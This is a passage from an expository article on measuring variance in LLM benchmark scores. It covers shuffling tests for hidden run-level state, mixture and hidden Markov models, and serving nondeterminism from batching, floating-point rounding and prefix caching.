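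In a comparison of two models, the effect of the prompt cancels out only if the prompt helps or hurts both models equally. On MMLU, the interaction between prompt and model, which does not cancel, was three times as large as the prompt's main effect.

### Models with unobserved factors

Generalizability theory can assign variance only to conditions that the evaluator has labelled. Other statistical models include unobserved quantities and estimate them from patterns in the scores.

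A *hierarchical model* assumes that the effects of related groups, such as days or subject areas, come from a common distribution. Its estimate for each group lies between that group's own average and the overall average, which is called *partial pooling*. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs on the same day, and the effects of different days also have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the only run on Tuesday is 6 points above the overall average, the model estimates Tuesday's effect as 3 points, because luck and the day are equally plausible explanations. If four runs on Tuesday average 6 points above, the estimate is 4.8 points.

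*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software for such models. The institute is a government body that tests AI systems. For pass/fail items, the framework models the log odds of success as a sum of effects. It is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior distribution for each effect and returns a range of plausible values. It is also designed for small evaluations, including ones with fewer than 20 results per task.

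In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items right. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning items. The hierarchical model gives coding and reasoning about equal weight, so its estimate of overall performance is about midway between the two scores.

Model comparison is the most useful feature for someone looking for missing state. Luettgau and colleagues fit several models to the same data and use an information criterion to estimate which would best predict new results. An evaluator who suspects that the date matters could fit one model with a date effect and one without. If the model with the date effect predicts better, scores probably differ between dates, but the comparison doesn't show what changed. The method also works only if someone recorded the date.

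*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of items. However, hierarchical models require more assumptions. NIST, the US standards agency, found that related mixed models use data more efficiently when the evaluator specifies them well, and notes that they offer some ways to check their assumptions.

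Some statistical models can find groups that nobody has labelled. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray consider tests in which many prompts are similar, so the results are not independent. Their model groups the prompts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A person still has to read the prompts in a group to see what they have in common.

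*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. Manifund's *Bayesian modelling of LLM capabilities from evals*, a research proposal, suggests treating abilities as factors. The word problems in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, seem to require both reading comprehension and arithmetic, and each ability should also affect scores on other benchmarks. The analysis estimates how strongly each score depends on each factor, but the researcher has to decide what to call the factors. If there are two or more, the researcher can usually replace them with combinations of them that fit the data equally well.

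*Item response theory* applies a similar idea to individual items. In a common version, the probability that test-taker j gets item i right is

1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_j − b_i)))

where θ_j is the test-taker's ability, b_i the item's difficulty, and a_i how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The test-takers are usually different models, but an evaluator could also enter ten runs of one model as ten test-takers. If their estimated abilities differed by more than chance predicts, something must have raised or lowered many items together in some of the runs. A faulty server and an altered system prompt could both produce that pattern, and the estimate of θ would not distinguish them.

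These methods often lead to the same conclusions as generalizability theory. Jackson reanalysed assessments of 214 managers and got comparable results from generalizability theory and latent-variable models, which include factor analysis. Switching methods is therefore unlikely to identify a condition that the data do not record.

### Limits of variance shares

The residual measures run-to-run variation alone only if the evaluator has run each cell more than once. With one run per cell in the invented example, the evaluator would see a single component of 0.10 and couldn't tell that 0.02 of it comes from the interaction between item and prompt and 0.08 from differences between runs.

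In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. They divided the error among transcripts, aspects, models and prompts, leaving a remainder that mixed noise with the interaction of all four. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share biases from similar training data. The decomposition supports the view that the models share errors, but it doesn't test the cause.

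The analysis can also attribute the effects of a condition that never changes during the study to something else. If an evaluator uses only one judge, the item component will include that judge's peculiar reactions to certain items. A similar error occurs when an unrecorded condition changes along with a recorded one. If an evaluator tests one wording on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the provider changes a server overnight, the analysis will count the server's effect as an effect of the wording. State can therefore be missing from the record even when the residual is small.

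Each condition's share of the variance also depends on which prompts and judges the evaluator chose. In a separate analysis, Messing compared sets of three judges. The interaction between item and judge made up 23.8% of the variance with the original set, 28.3% with three open-weight models and 60.6% with three leading closed models. A language model wrote the prompts as paraphrases, and people would probably have produced more varied ones, so Messing treats the prompt share as a lower bound. The estimates are also imprecise when a condition has few levels. Kishore's estimate of the variance component for differences in severity between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

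The share of variance left unexplained also depends on the scale. Messing's main analysis measured variance in probabilities. On the log-odds scale, where the gap between 98% and 99% is much larger than the gap between 50% and 51%, the interaction between item and judge rose from 44% to 87% of the variance for the same answers, and the residual fell from 28.5% to 1.8%. No fixed percentage of unexplained variance can therefore serve as a threshold for suspecting a missing variable.

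*Factor Variance Attribution*, a measure that Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, has a name that could suggest it avoids these problems. They studied LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing one token after another. Starting from a reference configuration, they changed one factor at a time, such as numerical precision, the type of processor or the number of steps. The measure is

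FVA = MS_between / (MS_between + MS_within)

where MS_between is the mean square for differences between the factors' average scores, and MS_within is the mean square for differences between settings of the same factor. A value of 0.5 means that the two are equal. On three question-answering benchmarks LLaDA's values were between 0.54 and 0.62, and all three 95% intervals included 0.5. On two programming benchmarks they were 0.77 and 0.79.

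These values are not shares of variance. Trying more extreme settings of one factor could raise or lower the result, depending on whether they moved that factor's average or only spread out its scores. Fang and colleagues warn that the measure depends on the factors, ranges and reference configuration, and say it summarizes the settings tried rather than attributing causes.

Changing one factor at a time also misses interactions. In a separate test of a later version of LLaDA on programming problems, choosing which tokens to mask again after each step at random, instead of by low confidence, lowered the success rate by 11.6 points with 128 steps and by 20.7 points with 512. An evaluator who tried only one number of steps would have missed this difference.

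A large residual is weak evidence of a missing variable. In a 2024 blog post, Mishra, Warr and colleagues described an experiment where two versions of ChatGPT scored student essays. They varied the difficulty of the essay, the student's race, the order of the prompt and other conditions, but two thirds of the variance in scores remained unexplained. They had expected these conditions to explain nearly all of it, and concluded that the rest must be noise in how the model generates text, because they knew of no other factor.

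Noise is a plausible explanation, since sampling alone can produce a large residual, but a factor the researchers didn't know about could also have contributed. According to the same post, companies change their models with little notice, and such a change during the experiment would have been an unrecorded condition. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to estimate how much variation sampling produces when everything else stays the same.

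In a pass/fail evaluation, the size of the residual is even less informative, because a cell's variance depends only on its pass rate, as in the earlier example with two groups of servers. Suppose that in the invented evaluation with 200 items, an unrecorded condition raises or lowers the pass rates of all the items in a run together, with a standard deviation of 2 points. That condition accounts for 0.0004 of the residual of 0.08, or half a percent, but it doubles the variance of the score between runs, which raises the standard deviation from 2.0 to 2.8 points.

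## Signs in the leftover variance that a variable is missing

When an unrecorded condition stays the same over many requests, those requests tend to pass or fail together, and an evaluator can notice this without knowing what the condition is. If the condition changes at random with every request, no analysis of the pass/fail results alone can detect it.

### Redrawn and persistent state

The item in the earlier example has a pass rate of 0.9 on sound servers, which handle three quarters of requests, and 0.5 on faulty ones. If the provider picks a server at random for every request, each request passes with probability 0.8, regardless of the other results. A particular sequence of n results with m passes has probability 0.8^m × 0.2^(n−m), so the number of passes follows a binomial distribution exactly. Every sequence would have the same probability if there were no hidden condition and the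 pass rate were simply 0.8, so no statistic computed from the results can distinguish the two cases.

Now suppose the provider sends each batch of ten requests to a single group of servers. Let P be the pass rate in a batch and X the number of passes. By the law of total variance,

Var(X) = E[10P(1 − P)] + Var(10P) = 10 × 0.13 + 100 × 0.03 = 4.3

With a new server for each request, the variance would be 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. The average is 8 passes either way. The server contributes 0.3 to the variance when it changes with every request and 3 when it persists, because its effect then adds up over the batch. If the provider picked a server again after five requests, the total variance would be 2.8. Sticky routing, where a provider keeps sending one user to the same servers, can cause this persistence.

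Statisticians call the excess over the binomial variance *overdispersion*. It multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of results in a batch and ρ is the correlation between two results in the same batch. Here ρ is 0.03/0.16, or 0.19, and the factor is 2.7. An evaluator needs several batches to detect overdispersion, since one batch from the faulty servers looks like ten tosses of a fair coin.

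The batches must also come from the same item. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers matched a reference, ten times per answer. On the part of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. This overdispersion can arise without a missing state because their calculation compares different items. If a model always misjudges one answer and never misjudges another, it will make 10 errors on the first and 0 on the second even under constant conditions.

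### The shuffling test

A condition that persists for a whole run can raise or lower many items together. To test for such a *shared run offset*, the evaluator arranges the results in a table with a row for each item and a column for each run, and then takes these steps:

1. Compute the score of each run and the variance of those scores.
2. Put the results within each row in a random order, with a new order for every row.
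3. Recompute the run scores and their variance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Find the share of tables, counting the original as one of them, whose variance is at least as large as the original's. This share is the p-value.

Shuffling within a row preserves each item's observed pass rate. But the columns no longer correspond to real runs, so the effects of an offset that changed many items in one run are scattered across all the columns. If no such offset exists, the original table is no more likely than any shuffled one.

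Suppose four items each fail once in three runs, and all four failures fall in the second run, so the scores are 4, 0 and 4. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to place the failures, and three of them put all the failures in the same run, so p is 3/81, or 0.037.

On average, the variance of the shuffled tables equals the chance baseline estimated from the same data, including the correction for a small number of runs. The procedure is therefore Cochran's Q test without its large-sample approximation, which helps when only a few items are undecided.

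The test needs a fair number of runs to detect an offset reliably. If the offset varies between runs as much as chance does, it doubles the variance between runs, and an evaluator testing at the 5% level would detect it about half the time with ten runs and about 70% of the time with twenty. The columns must also be runs made at different times or under conditions that could have differed, unlike the arbitrary run numbers in the LeetCode study.

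The test will miss a condition that helps some items as much as it hurts others, because such a condition barely changes the run scores. To look for one, the evaluator can count the items on which each pair of runs agrees. Shuffling doesn't change the average agreement. But runs in the same state will agree more often with each other than with runs in other states, so agreement will vary more between pairs in the original table than in the shuffled ones.

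The same method works for other labels. *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks language models by the performance of their code, shuffles the model labels on solutions within each combination of problem and programming language, then compares the spread of the models' estimated strengths before and after. An evaluator could do the same with account or server labels.

### Large swings in two recent studies

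In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) measured a run offset on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs to solve 120 puzzles, and a search procedure altered and recombined them, sometimes using the model to make further changes. The researchers ran one configuration eight times, with the same saved programs and the same random seed for the search. The scores ranged from 63.3 to 68.3 puzzles solved, with a standard deviation of 1.86.

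Repeats of the search within a single run had a standard error of only about 0.9 solves. Subtracting the variances gives

√(1.86² − 0.9²) = 1.63

which the researchers call a shared run-level offset. More repeats within a run do not average it out. They calculate that three repeats within one run still leave a standard error of 1.71 solves, whereas three separate runs would reduce it to about 1.07.

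The subtraction shows that runs differ by more than the repeats within them, but it doesn't show that many puzzles rose or fell together. Only 23 of the 120 puzzles had different scores in different runs. If each of those had switched between solved and unsolved independently, the standard deviation would be between 1.7 and 2.6, depending on how often each was solved, and the observed value is 1.86. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute the differences to non-determinism in the provider's responses, which could just be ordinary sampling. Shuffling the run labels within each puzzle would show whether the puzzles moved together.

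In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) found much larger swings on Codeforces, a programming contest site. They rated models on chess's Elo scale by finding the rating that fits each model's rank among the human contestants. A 400-point lead implies a 91% chance of finishing ahead. Five models each entered the same eight contests three times, with three solutions per problem and a fixed rule for the order of submissions.

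| Model | Lowest average of a run | Highest average of a run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 1483.1 | 1832.1 | 349 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 1364.6 | 1580.0 | 215 |
| Kimi K2 | 1919.3 | 1948.3 | 29 |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the swings to the models solving different problems in different runs, but they don't calculate how large the swings would be by chance alone. One of their results suggests that chance could be enough. In one of the hardest contests, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points. Averaged over eight contests, the difference from that one problem is 169 points.

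Suppose a model had two problems like this in different contests and solved each half the time. Even if nothing else varied, the highest and lowest of its three run averages would differ by 337 points 28% of the time. MiniMax-M2's difference of 349 was also the largest of the five models, so it is a poor guide to the typical model. Testing whether chance caused the swings would require the results for each problem. The test could shuffle the run labels within each problem and recalculate the ratings, which would account for the outsized effect of a few problems.

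### Other signs

Other patterns can reveal conditions that last for several runs, or that affect only some users.

| Sign | Statistic | Possible missing state | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring runs have similar scores | Correlation between each score and the next | A condition that outlasts one run | Neighbouring measurements share data |
| Scores drift or cycle | Slope of the score over time, or strength of each cycle | Gradual updates or changing server load | The evaluator tried many trends or cycles |
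| Scores jump | Difference in average before and after a date | A new model version or new serving software | A noisy service, or a superficial change |
| Scores cluster by account or provider | Variance between group averages | Different routing or model variants | Groups differ in a recorded setting or in time of day |
| Scores form two groups | Largest gap between sorted scores | Two versions or two groups of servers | One item has a large effect on the score |
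| Scores vary less than chance predicts | Observed variance divided by the baseline | Cached answers | A fixed seed, or a baseline that is too high |

The evaluator can get a p-value for correlation, drift and jumps by shuffling whole runs, which keeps the scores and any run offsets but removes their order in time. An evaluator who tries six independent statistics at the 5% level has about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm, so it is best to choose the statistic before looking at the scores.

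**Correlation between neighbours.** If S_t is the score of run t and S̄ the average score, the usual statistic is

r = Σ (S_t − S̄)(S_{t+1} − S̄) / Σ (S_t − S̄)²

For ten unrelated runs, the correlation r is usually between about −0.6 and 0.4, so only a strong correlation stands out. Overlapping data will also produce a strong correlation. If each point on a chart averages the last 24 hours, neighbouring hourly points share 23 of their 24 measurements and will be similar even if the service never changes.

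**Drift and cycles.** Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no significant drift, but a Fourier analysis, which splits a series into cycles of different lengths, showed six significant peaks that together accounted for 20.3% of the variance. They interpret these peaks as a daily rhythm that varies over the week, and suggest that providers may take shortcuts when their servers are busy.

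Based on the paper's own numbers, a small cycle could still exist, but one that explains a fifth of the variance seems unlikely. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260 on a scale from 0 to 1, so chance alone would give the average of ten answers a variance of 0.260²/10, or about 0.0068. The variance of the series, calculated from the strength of the peaks and their reported share, was about 0.0069, so chance could account for nearly all of it. The paper also tests each of roughly 87 frequencies at the 5% level, which would produce about four false peaks in pure noise.

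*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a smaller test in which GPT-4.1 repeated the same task over five days. It responded faster at the weekend, presumably because the servers were less busy, but the average results stayed fairly stable. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, which the researchers considered normal fluctuation given the usual failure rate. Short series can also easily show a trend by chance. DeepSeek v3.1's Codeforces average rose from the first run to the third, but three unrelated scores will be in rising order one time in six.

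Sudden jumps are easier to see in token probabilities, which have no sampling noise. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. On real services these fluctuate a little even when nobody has changed the model, so a small difference between two requests doesn't show that the model has changed. They therefore compared each token's average log probability over 24 requests with its average over the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference across tokens. They reported a change only if this figure was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

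They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a week of testing on one endpoint has a little under a 2% chance of including a change. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Lambda and Nebius replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One change was probably harmless. The names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

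The method is sensitive because it uses log probabilities rather than answers, so it requires a service that returns them. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training, and hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. However, it doesn't show what changed or whether test scores are affected. For ordinary scores, an evaluator can keep a running total of each score minus the long-run average. The total wanders around zero if nothing changes, but rises or falls steadily after scores jump to a new level. Chauvin and colleagues suggest this type of chart, called a CUSUM chart, as an alternative to their own test.

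**Clustering by account or provider.** Companies may route different accounts to different model variants without saying so. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by rotating five trials of each chatbot among several accounts with the same subscription and settings. They sent all requests from the same network, but note that this cannot rule out hidden A/B tests.

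In one study, two runs on the same question agreed 2.1 percentage points less often through the chatbot websites than through the programming interfaces. Agreement can fall without hidden routing, because two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the pass rate, and this probability falls as p moves closer to one half. To separate differences between accounts from variation between runs, an evaluator would have each account do several runs, mixed in time with the other accounts' runs, and then compare the results with those obtained by shuffling the account labels among the runs.

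Differences between providers often have ordinary causes. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), companies that host the same open-weight model may offer different variants of it and set different limits on input length. An evaluator should record the variant and the input limit before attributing a difference to a hidden cause.

**Two groups of scores.** If a provider sends all 100 items in a run to the same one of two server groups, with the pass rates from the example, most runs will score close to 90% and the rest close to 50%. But the single Codeforces problem worth 169 points would also split a model's averages into two groups if nothing else varied much. Before looking for two server groups, the evaluator should remove the most influential items one at a time and see whether the gap remains.

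**Less variance than chance.** Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues show how much variation saved answers can hide. When they repeated a search four times from one saved set of programs, without any new calls to the model, the standard deviation was 0.19 solves. With three newly generated sets, it was 2.24. The researchers saved the programs themselves, but a provider that reuses stored answers would similarly hide variation from an evaluator who did not know about it.

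The shuffling test cannot detect this kind of caching, because the estimated baseline falls to zero along with the observed variance. Comparing the texts works better, since a long answer sampled at temperature 1 should almost never recur word for word. If the original table varies much less than the shuffled ones, successes on some items must be offsetting failures on others. This could happen if the items in a run share a fixed budget of time or tokens.

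### Mixture models

A *mixture model* assumes that each batch of repeats comes from one of several hidden states, each with its own pass rate. In the server example, the probability of x passes in n repeats is

0.75 × Bin(x; n, 0.9) + 0.25 × Bin(x; n, 0.5)

where Bin(x; n, p) is the binomial probability of x passes at pass rate p. The evaluator sees only the counts and has to estimate the pass rates and the weights.

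A mixture of k states has 2k − 1 unknowns, namely k pass rates and k − 1 weights, since the weights must add up to 1. The number of passes in n repeats can take n + 1 values, whose probabilities also add up to 1, so their distribution gives only n independent numbers. The evaluator therefore needs at least 2k − 1 repeats per batch, or three for two states and five for three states. Blischke proved in 1964 that this number is necessary and sufficient, as *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) recounts. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) traces the bound to work by Teicher in 1963 and describes how others extended it to results with more than two outcomes.

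All the repeats in a batch must use the same item and the same state. If the state changes with every request, each batch effectively contains one repeat, and the data show only the average pass rate.

With only two repeats per batch, we can estimate only the average and variance of the pass rate. The server example has an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.03. So does a mixture in which half the batches have a pass rate of 0.973 and half have 0.627. In both cases, a batch of two has two passes 67% of the time, one pass 26% of the time and none 7% of the time. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) shows this problem in a simulation of two binomials. With two repeats per batch, the estimates spread along a curve of equally good solutions, and collecting more batches does not narrow them to one.

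Three repeats per batch are enough in principle to distinguish the server example from the alternative, but an evaluator would need well over a thousand batches to do so reliably. The probability of three passes is 57.8% in the server example and 58.4% in the alternative. Longer batches are much more informative, provided the state lasts for the whole batch.

A mixture model can also give confident but wrong estimates if pass rates vary for other reasons. Zhang and Martinez fitted a two-state mixture to their repeated judgments, with one state for answers that matched the reference and one for answers that did not. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the mixture's 95% intervals missed the actual rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers, and the mixture underestimated the total error rate. It assumed that all answers in a state were equally easy to judge, so it counted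 consistent errors as correct judgments.

Zhang and Martinez then let pass rates vary within each state. On the balanced part of the benchmark, the intervals for the same error rate contained the true value 90% of the time. Allowing this variation raises the minimum number of repeats needed for two states from three to five. An evaluator who fits a mixture to counts from many different items may make the same mistake and find two "states" that are only easy and hard items.

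### Hidden Markov models

A mixture model ignores the order of the results. A *hidden Markov model* uses the order to estimate how long each state lasts. It has a pass rate for each state and a table of transition probabilities

A_jk = P(state k now | state j at the previous request)

If every row of this table is the same, the previous state has no effect and the model draws the state independently at each request. If the diagonal entries are close to 1, the state usually stays the same from one request to the next.

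Suppose the provider keeps the current group of servers with probability 0.95 at each request, and otherwise picks a group at random in the usual proportions. Results h requests apart then have a correlation of 0.19 × 0.95^h, which is 0.18 for neighbours and 0.07 for results 20 requests apart. To measure this decay, the evaluator needs the order of the requests, which is lost if results are stored only by item.

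Neuroscientists have used these models to find hidden states in animals. *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) studied 37 mice that turned a wheel to indicate which side of a screen a pattern was on. Mice sometimes make mistakes even when the pattern is easy to see. Researchers had usually modelled these lapses as independent, so that inattention on one trial did not make inattention on the next any more likely.

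A hidden Markov model with three states predicted the choices of all 37 mice better than the coin-toss model did. One mouse was right 80% of the time overall, but 90% of the time in an "engaged" state and only 60% and 58% of the time in two states where it favoured one side. Its probability of staying in the same state from one trial to the next was between 0.94 and 0.98. On 900 trials that Ashwood and colleagues held out from fitting, the three-state model gave the mouse's choices a probability about 10²⁴ times higher than the coin-toss model did.

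Ashwood and colleagues also show that both models can produce the same curve of average choices against stimulus strength. The order of the choices distinguishes the models.

An evaluator who adapts this method has to account for how hard each question is, because a series of hard questions will otherwise look like a bad state. Ashwood and colleagues did the equivalent by including stimulus strength in the model for each state. Reshuffling the questions for each run also helps.

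The number of states is partly a matter of choice. Four or five states predicted the mice's behaviour slightly better than three, but the researchers kept three because they were easier to interpret. The fourth state mostly divided the engaged state into two similar ones. Adding states can also fit noise, so evaluators should compare models on results they did not use for fitting.

Even a well-supported state is only a statistical label until someone finds a measurable condition that correlates with it. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports such conditions in mice. The researchers trained the mice on a running wheel, with long pauses between trials, so that the animals would range from drowsy to highly aroused. The mice again switched between performance states, which the researchers could predict from arousal and from movements that were not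 part of the task.

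## Checking the serving system: batch size, precision and hardware

Chance variance is zero at temperature 0, so the variation between DeepSWE-preview's runs at that setting must have come from something in the state. The server is worth checking first, because its answer to a request can depend on how many other people are using it at the time.

### How rounding changes an answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer than three decimal digits.

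A graphics processor (GPU) shares this arithmetic among many cores. When the server processes many requests together, in a *batch*, each core can do a whole sum for one request. With only a few requests, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which can slightly change the total.

Batch size depends on what other users send at the same moment. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He argued that this is the main reason nearly all hosted models vary at temperature 0. A GPU can give a different result for one row of a matrix when it multiplies that row alone than when it multiplies 2,048 rows together. He also showed that multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives the same result to the last bit, which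 is evidence against the earlier common explanation that outputs vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order.

The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests, processed in the same way, always produces the same answers. But that set includes requests from other users, which an evaluator can't see, so their traffic is missing state in the evaluation.

The rounding usually doesn't change the text, because the most probable token is much more probable than the next, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a model's next word was "know" with probability 49.75% or "have" with 43.91%. On a different system configuration, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. At temperature 0, the model picks "know" on the first configuration and "have" on the second, and it then generates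 the rest of each answer from a different text.

How often this happens depends on the margin, which is the difference between the two highest logits. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured margins for three small models on three types of GPU. The median margin was between 4 and 19, but about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1. Switching to another type of GPU typically changed the margin by about 0.06. A token flips if the change is larger than the margin and in the right direction, so if g is the margin and Δ the change,

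p = ½ E[P(g < |Δ|)]

and an answer of L tokens diverges with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. For small margins, P(g < x) is roughly proportional to x, with a slope between 0.06 and 0.17. A slope of 0.1 and a change of 0.063 give a p of about 0.3%. At that rate, 47% of answers with 200 tokens would diverge, and 96% of answers with 1,000 tokens. The formula is only approximate, and its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rates that Cooper and colleagues measured. It also implies that ten times more precision makes flips ten times rarer but never eliminates them.

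### The thousand-request experiment

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0 and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

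He then replaced the relevant *kernels*, small programs that run on the GPU, with *batch-invariant* ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the differences, because the model, prompt and temperature stayed the same.

Only operations that add up many numbers need the change, and a language model has three of them:

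- **Normalisation** rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the sum of their squares. The simplest fix is to give each token's whole sum to one core, even if other cores are idle.
- **Matrix multiplication** is fastest with different kernel settings for different batch sizes. He used one setting for all of them, which cost about 20% of the speed.
- **Attention**, which combines information from earlier tokens, is the hardest. The server may process a long prompt in pieces or split the earlier tokens among cores. He fixed the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces, so that 1,000 earlier tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232, rather than four of 250 on one occasion and two of 500 on another.

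In a speed test with a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced the deterministic version's time to 42 seconds.

### Deterministic modes

Serving software soon adopted these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another widely used serving program. In 50 trials that mixed prompts of different lengths, ordinary SGLang gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode gave one. The deterministic mode was 34% slower on average with the two faster attention kernels.

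SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature 0. It computes the random part of each draw from a seed supplied with the request, so the same input and seed give the same sample in any batch. An evaluator can therefore remove the effects of batching and still use sampling. If repeated runs with the same seeds still differ, something other than batching or the random draws must have changed.

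At launch the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and LMSYS vouched for it only on one GPU or two working together. It now works with more hardware and more of the features that speed up serving. As of 2026, SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists several attention kernels that can reuse stored results in this mode, though FlashInfer, one of the most common, still can't. vLLM has a similar mode, which operators turn on with an environment variable. It once required NVIDIA's H100 generation or newer, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* now also lists older NVIDIA GPUs and some from AMD and Intel.

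An alternative to batch-invariant kernels is to pad batches so that ordinary kernels always run on shapes that give the same result. *CoRun* (2026) does this and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. *Vosti* (2026) points out that what the kernels receive depends on the scheduler and the cache, so those have to be deterministic too.

A deterministic mode may also give different answers on different hardware. Cooper and colleagues ran their three models on four benchmarks in BF16 at temperature 0. The output text differed between at least one pair of GPU types on 31% to 100% of problems. Repeated runs on the same GPU differed in 6% to 25% of comparisons for ten of the twelve model-benchmark combinations, and never for the other two. They had to hold constant the date that one model's template puts in the prompt, because a change of date could look like a hardware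 effect.

Doing the arithmetic in the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, reduced the differences between GPU types to at most 0.51% of problems. Cooper and colleagues then wrote kernels that also add numbers in the same order on every GPU. With these kernels, only one problem in one of the twelve combinations still differed, because of an attention kernel they had not replaced.

### Cached results as missing state

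Like traffic, earlier prompts can affect how a server processes a request. Most serving programs keep intermediate results from those prompts and reuse them when a new prompt starts with the same text. This *prefix caching* saves a lot of computation for agents, which send the whole conversation again at every step. It also changes how the server groups its calculations, which changes how it rounds.

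*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with 80 multi-step tasks in which a model had to use software tools. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and sent one request at a time, so batching could not have an effect. With prefix caching off, repeated runs produced the same tokens with the same log probabilities in all ten configurations of model, precision and software. With prefix caching on, between 9% and 78% of the tasks went differently on a repeat.

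Much of this came from one default setting in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The setting turns on a second cache, which stores whole conversations. In one configuration, 31 of 80 tasks changed when repeated with this cache on, and only one changed with it off. When the researchers restored the prefix cache to the same state before each request, every answer repeated exactly.

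The server's output therefore depended on both the request and the cache, but evaluators normally record only the request. The response includes, at most, one piece of information about the cache, the number of tokens the server reused. Evaluators who run their own server can clear the cache or restart the server between runs. The researchers warn that llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reports success without erasing it, so it is worth checking the reused-token count afterwards.

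### Effects on scores

These figures are a poor guide to how much scores vary, because different texts often lead to the same answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* also compared cached and uncached answers to 500 grade-school mathematics problems. The text differed on 45% of them, but only 12 answers changed between right and wrong. Nine of those changes favoured the cached version and three the uncached one, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.15). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) similarly found that prefix caching changed about half of the texts, but the differences in accuracy were centred near zero.

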